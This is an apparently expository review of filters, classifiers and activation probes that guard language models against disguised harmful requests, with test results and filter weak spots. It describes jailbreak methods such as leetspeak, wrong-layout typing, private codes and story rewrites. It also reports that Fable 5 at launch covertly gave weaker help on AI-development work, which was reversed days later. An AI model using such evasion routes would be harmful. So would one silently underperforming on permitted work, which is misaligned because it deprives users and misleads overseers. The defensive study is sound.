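A filter has to learn something about the content of disguised requests to separate harmful ones from harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* is a filter made by training Qwen3-0.6B, a general model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 464,092 Russian and English examples. About 8% of these had one of eight alterations, such as leetspeak, random capitals or invisible characters. Its developers altered both harmful and harmless examples so that the filter couldn't simply learn that odd text is harmful.

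One of the eight imitates a common accident, which is typing Russian with the keyboard set to English. "Привет" ("hi") comes out as "ghbdtn". Another, transliteration, writes it as "privet". The main test used 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, each in its original form and with eight alterations:

| Form of the request | In training? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
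|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols replacing letters | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewrite | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

For harmless requests, the 5.3% in the top row is a fairer baseline than the 1.6% from the larger set of clean requests, because it covers the unaltered versions of the same 450 requests. The filter is still noticeably worse at both tasks when the text is altered.

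The three alterations missing from training don't test unfamiliar codes very well. Lower case and capitals are hardly disguises, and the informal rewrite changes the wording, so no decoding could restore the original. The filter missed 30.7% of harmful requests after that rewrite, the highest rate in the table, which suggests that the filter depends partly on familiar phrasing. The test also omits three alterations from training, including leetspeak, so the published results don't show whether training on leetspeak helped.

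A mistake during development gives better evidence about how the filter handles unfamiliar codes. The developers used slightly different keyboard tables for training and testing, so five letters became punctuation in the training data but stayed the same in the test. That version missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. The miss rate fell to 12.5% after the developers matched the tables, but they also rebalanced the training data, so matching the tables may not account for the whole improvement. In an earlier version, removing the keyboard examples from training raised the miss rate from 35.7% to 62.6%. The filter seems to have learned a particular substitution table and little about how to work out a new one.

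A comparison with other filters on the same Russian requests shows what the training achieved. The figures for altered text are averages over all eight alterations:

| Filter | Misses, original text | Misses, altered text | False alarms, altered text | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 14% | 21% | 12% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 9% | 18% | 4% | 97 ms |
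| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 8% | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed far fewer altered requests than the Qwen3Guard filter of the same size, with almost the same false-positive rate. But it had a similar lead on unaltered text, so training on disguised text may not explain the difference. Its developers also wrote the test requests and used them to guide their work, which gives it an advantage. The largest Qwen3Guard missed slightly more altered requests than HiveTraceGuard-Pro but had fewer than half as many false positives.

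BELLS-O did not test Qwen3Guard on disguised prompts, and these results partly fill that gap. The 8B version missed 8% of the original harmful requests and 15% of the mildly disguised ones, which is much better than the dedicated detectors did in BELLS-O. However, the Russian test contains no Base64 or ciphers, and Qwen3Guard might do much worse on those.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro still had a trade-off between misses and false alarms after training on more data. In one round, the developers cut false alarms on wrong-layout text from 26.2% to 22.2%, but misses on altered harmful text rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and they rejected the change. They also considered copying the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model. On a smaller sample of wrong-layout text, that model flagged 82.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 25.3% for the small filter. A much larger model can evidently handle a particular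 disguise worse than a small one trained on it.

The filter in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections, but at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps with its training data, so the result may partly reflect familiarity. *SingGuard-NSFA*, whose filters cover encoded and multilingual attacks, kept training and test data more separate by writing the test prompts from different templates and removing near-copies of training examples. All four of its filters then had F1 scores of at least 94%, where F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. On prompts adapted from five other groups' datasets, the largest filter scored 91.3%. This is a better test of new material, but the score covers disguised and ordinary prompts together.

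### Restoring the plain text first

Normalization converts disguised text back to plain text before a filter classifies it. It suits the wrong-layout problem well because a lookup table can turn "ghbdtn" back into "привет" exactly. If the table did this for the whole test, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's misses should return to about 4% and its false alarms to about 5%. The filter has no such step, so it has to use the same 0.6 billion parameters to decode the text and classify its content. A few lines of ordinary software would decode the text better, provided that they use the right table and can detect when a user has typed Russian in the wrong layout.

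Many disguises can be read in more than one way. In Zychlinski and Kainan's leetspeak table, both I and L become 1, so "8411" could stand for "ball", "bail", "Bali" or the number 8,411. Rejoining spaced letters is also ambiguous, because "t o g e t h e r" could be "together" or "to get her". A language model can usually choose the right reading from context, which a lookup table can't do.

Normalization can also damage text that nobody disguised:

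- Removing diacritics merges different words. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ̀* (vehicle) and *ọkọ́* (hoe) all become *oko*, which means "farm".
- Replacing Cyrillic letters with their Latin look-alikes turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into "cop".
- Deleting invisible characters removes the zero-width non-joiner, which standard Persian spelling uses inside many words.
- Decoding anything that could be Base64 turns ordinary words into gibberish. "Tomatoes" has eight letters, all of them in the Base64 alphabet, so a decoder will accept it. Computer code, meanwhile, often contains real Base64 for images or keys.

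Some of these mistakes are easy to limit. A filter can replace look-alike characters only in words that mix alphabets, and keep decoded Base64 only if it is readable text. It can also judge the original and several possible readings, and block the prompt if any of them looks harmful. That catches more disguises, but each extra reading adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and judges five readings of each prompt, it could flag nearly 5% of harmless prompts.

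Normalization also works only for the codes its developers thought of. A keyboard table doesn't help with a Caesar cipher, and a program that tries all 25 shifts doesn't help with a code the user makes up and explains in the prompt.

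## Deployed systems and filters that use the model's own understanding

Anthropic and Google have gone beyond normalization with filters that are trained on many kinds of altered text, check the protected model's replies, or use the model's activations. Both companies also train their models to refuse. Most of the evidence on how well these defenses work together comes from the companies themselves.

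### Training a filter from written rules

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described an input filter and an output filter in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The filters are named after a "constitution," a written list of what they should allow and block. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

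The researchers turned the list into training data using a language model without refusal training. The model wrote requests on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers then translated or paraphrased copies of the text, applied known jailbreak techniques, or combined several of these changes, while keeping the meaning the same. The prototype's training data included altered versions of both harmful and harmless examples, which should make a filter less likely to treat all odd-looking text as an attack.

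The input filter also learned to block prompts in which the user tries to set up a code with the model or asks for a reply nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. It can therefore stop some disguised requests without decoding them.

The researchers built both of the prototype's filters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get past the filters, and about 183 people made serious attempts over more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for real use.

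The testers tried many methods, including encodings. The most successful reports mainly relied on rewording questions to sound innocent or on getting very long replies that happened to score well in the grading, so a filter that handles encodings well can still miss harmful requests written in plain English.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts to see what each defense contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training, and 14% against the ordinary Claude model. Adding the input filter cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output filter too cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training seems to have lowered the rate only slightly, but the rate was already low without it, probably because testers had often changed what the questions asked for.

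An improved version used filters made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. On a set of jailbreaks that included changes missing from the filters' training, the success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. The 86% isn't typical of jailbreaks, because the researchers had removed those that failed even against a model without refusal training. The filters raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

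These results are more encouraging than the keyboard-layout tests of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which did poorly on a substitution table it hadn't learned. Sharma and colleagues found that filters generally became more robust with size, more training data and more kinds of alteration. Larger input filters also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar changes. But the overall success rate covers many techniques, so it could hide a weak result for a particular cipher or language.

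### Plain replies and disguised replies

The output filter did better than the input filter on unfamiliar jailbreaks. One reason is that the researchers had altered the prompts, while the replies were often ordinary text that the filter could read without decoding. The jailbreaks also tended to make the model's replies worse, and the researchers suspect this made those replies look more suspicious.

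An output filter has to stop a harmful reply before the user has read too much of it. Anthropic's filter updates its score after every token and stops the reply when the score passes a cutoff. The researchers examined 10,000 replies to jailbreaks and found that the filter had stopped 117 of them only after some harmful information had appeared. During the public test, a bug in the surrounding software also let some testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply.

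If the reply is also in Base64, the output filter has to decode it, but everything it needs is in the reply. A private code is harder. If the user has told the model to write "umbrellas" for "tomatoes," even a more capable output filter couldn't be certain what "umbrellas" means in "Give the umbrellas two liters tonight" without the prompt.

The exchange classifier's main advantage is that it reads both sides of the conversation. This helps when a user scatters a request through a long prompt, because the model often puts the pieces together at the start of its reply. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), people found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on a system with separate filters, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

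### A cheap first check

The exchange classifier was expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front of it. The first check can raise many false alarms because an alarm only sends the exchange to a better filter. In their final version, an activation probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout the exchange. If its score is high enough, a filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

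final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

| System | Computation, relative to separate filters | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

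The researchers ran the final system in a shadow deployment in December 2025, where it scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the filter, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. At the same cutoff, the probe would have been unusable alone because it would have flagged the full 5.5%.

The savings in computation are large, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the rate for the separate filters, testers would have found about four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The protected models and some of the test questions also differed between systems. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on nearly every question in a field) for the third system in the table.

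Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. That comparison overstates what the new design achieved, because the separate filters in their own tests flagged only 0.073%.

In 2025, OpenAI was using a two-stage system. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which needs more compute, runs only if it does. A disguise that hides the subject could keep the second classifier from running, although a plainly worded reply might still trigger it.

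### How a probe reads a long prompt

Google DeepMind describes its probes in more detail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their preferred probe works in four steps:

1. Gemini processes the prompt as usual. The probe reads the activation of every token at a layer halfway through the model.
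2. A very small neural network turns each activation into a score, *v*, for how harmful that part of the text seems, and a weight, *α*, for how much the score should count.
3. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, the probe calculates the weighted average Σ*αv* / Σ*α*.
4. The highest average anywhere in the prompt becomes the prompt's score. (The full probe has ten sets of scores and weights, called attention heads.)

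Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, all with the same weight. A ten-token request scores 8 on every token, and the remaining 990 tokens score −1. The average over the whole prompt is

(10 × 8 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.91,

which looks harmless if the cutoff is 0. The highest ten-token average is 8, so the probe catches the request. If just one token scored 8 by accident, the highest average would be (8 − 9) / 10 = −0.1, and the probe would let the prompt through.

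How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens matters a lot for long prompts. The researchers hid harmful requests in computer code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them. The preferred probe missed 3.0% and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, though its training included only short prompts. One probe that used the highest-scoring token caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

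Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly whether prompts were harmful. Because Flash is the protected model too, this compares two ways of using the same model's understanding:

| Test | Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe on its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
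| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe did better on existing jailbreaks, which apply a fixed change to the text, such as adding a string of characters at the end. It did much worse when another model had worked the request into a story. The researchers don't give separate figures for leetspeak or ciphers, but they cite earlier work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against ciphers better than language models did.

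The overall error rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It was 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.64% for the preferred probe and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. In the full results, Flash and Pro both had lower error rates than every probe, although the caption of the paper's main chart describes the probes as better than language models. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

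The combined system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is below a lower cutoff or above an upper one, and sends everything in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either Flash or the probe alone, though the margins of error were wide. The paper also reports that a combination can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The paper covers screening prompts, not replies, and the researchers say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defense.

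### Why a probe's mistakes are different

A probe combines features of a filter and the model it protects. Like a filter, it can block a request that the model would have answered. But it reads the model's internal activations, so it doesn't have to decode the text itself. The theorem by Ball and colleagues doesn't cover filters with this access.

A probe's misses may also be less dangerous than a text filter's. Take the earlier invented example of a text filter that misses 70% of disguised requests, readable or not, and a model that refuses 60% of those it reads. If a probe instead flags 90% of the requests that the model can read and none of the others, the results are:

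| Share the model can read | Check | Requests missed by the check | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Text filter | 70% | 9.8% |
| 35% | Probe | 68.5% | 1.4% |
| 95% | Text filter | 70% | 26.6% |
| 95% | Probe | 14.5% | 3.8% |

With the weaker model, the probe and the text filter miss almost the same share of requests, but the text filter lets through seven times as many answers. The model can't understand most of the requests that the probe misses. When the model gets better at reading disguised text, the probe catches more of it.

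That pattern depends on the model forming a clear signal for harm whenever it understands a request. In a study, He and colleagues found something similar after teaching a model several ciphers. But scores along the harmfulness direction can be lower in languages such as Khmer, so a developer still has to test the probe on disguised and translated text, including harmless examples.

Probes also make different mistakes from filters that read the text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe's scores matched a text filter's less closely than two text filters' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a text filter also stopped more jailbreaks than combining the two text filters. On its own, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless science questions. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations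 per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

### Sending a request to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, sends some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them. It does this when a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, and the user gets a notice. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

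Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive. If a harmless encoded note about tomatoes sets off a filter, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one. Anthropic can therefore set the filters to flag more doubtful requests. Rerouting also limits the damage if a request is harmful, because Opus 4.8 has its own refusal training and filters, and has less of the knowledge needed to help.

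In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to Opus. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% flagged in December 2025, because a session may contain many exchanges and Fable 5's filters covered most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

The filters needed changes almost immediately. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed no unique ability, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. Access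 returned on July 1. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether the method involved disguised text.

Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. It rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that switches to a weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. By then, Opus 5 was answering those requests. With Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filters, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that drop came from Anthropic now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from better judgment by the filters.

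The filters also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page available in October 2026. This matters for disguised text because a document the user didn't write may contain a hidden instruction.

Refusal training still matters when a filter misses something, and it doesn't necessarily improve with each new model. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 system card that the underlying model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. This is slight evidence against the defense hypothesis.

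### What outsiders can't verify

People outside Anthropic can see when Fable 5 switches to another model, but not what Fable 5 would have done without the filter. Suppose a tester sends 100 disguised harmful requests. The filter reroutes 90, and the model refuses 8 of the remaining 10. The tester can infer little from that 80% refusal rate about how the model would have handled the other 90. It might have refused nearly all of them because they were obviously harmful, or answered many because its development relied on the filter for protection. Anthropic can find out by turning off the filters, but most outsiders can't.

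The same problem affects tests of ability. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% because of complications with the safeguards. On another test, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. A low score on encoded questions could therefore mean either that Fable 5 can't read the code or that a filter reacted to the code.

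Outsiders may not know that a safeguard is active. At launch, Fable 5 gave less effective help with some work on building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) highlighted the system card passage that disclosed this in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic reversed the policy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). While the hidden limits were in place, a tester could have mistaken them for a lack of ability.

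Figures from live traffic leave out the harmful requests that nobody noticed. A flag rate of 0.05% of exchanges doesn't show how many flags were correct or how many attacks got through. The error rates for Google's probes come from test sets, so they don't measure this for Gemini's users either.

Outside testing of Fable 5 provides some evidence, but the published results lack detail. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. Another partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-turn harmful cybersecurity requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't say how many of those techniques used ciphers, leetspeak or low-resource languages, or whether the model or a filter stopped each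 request.
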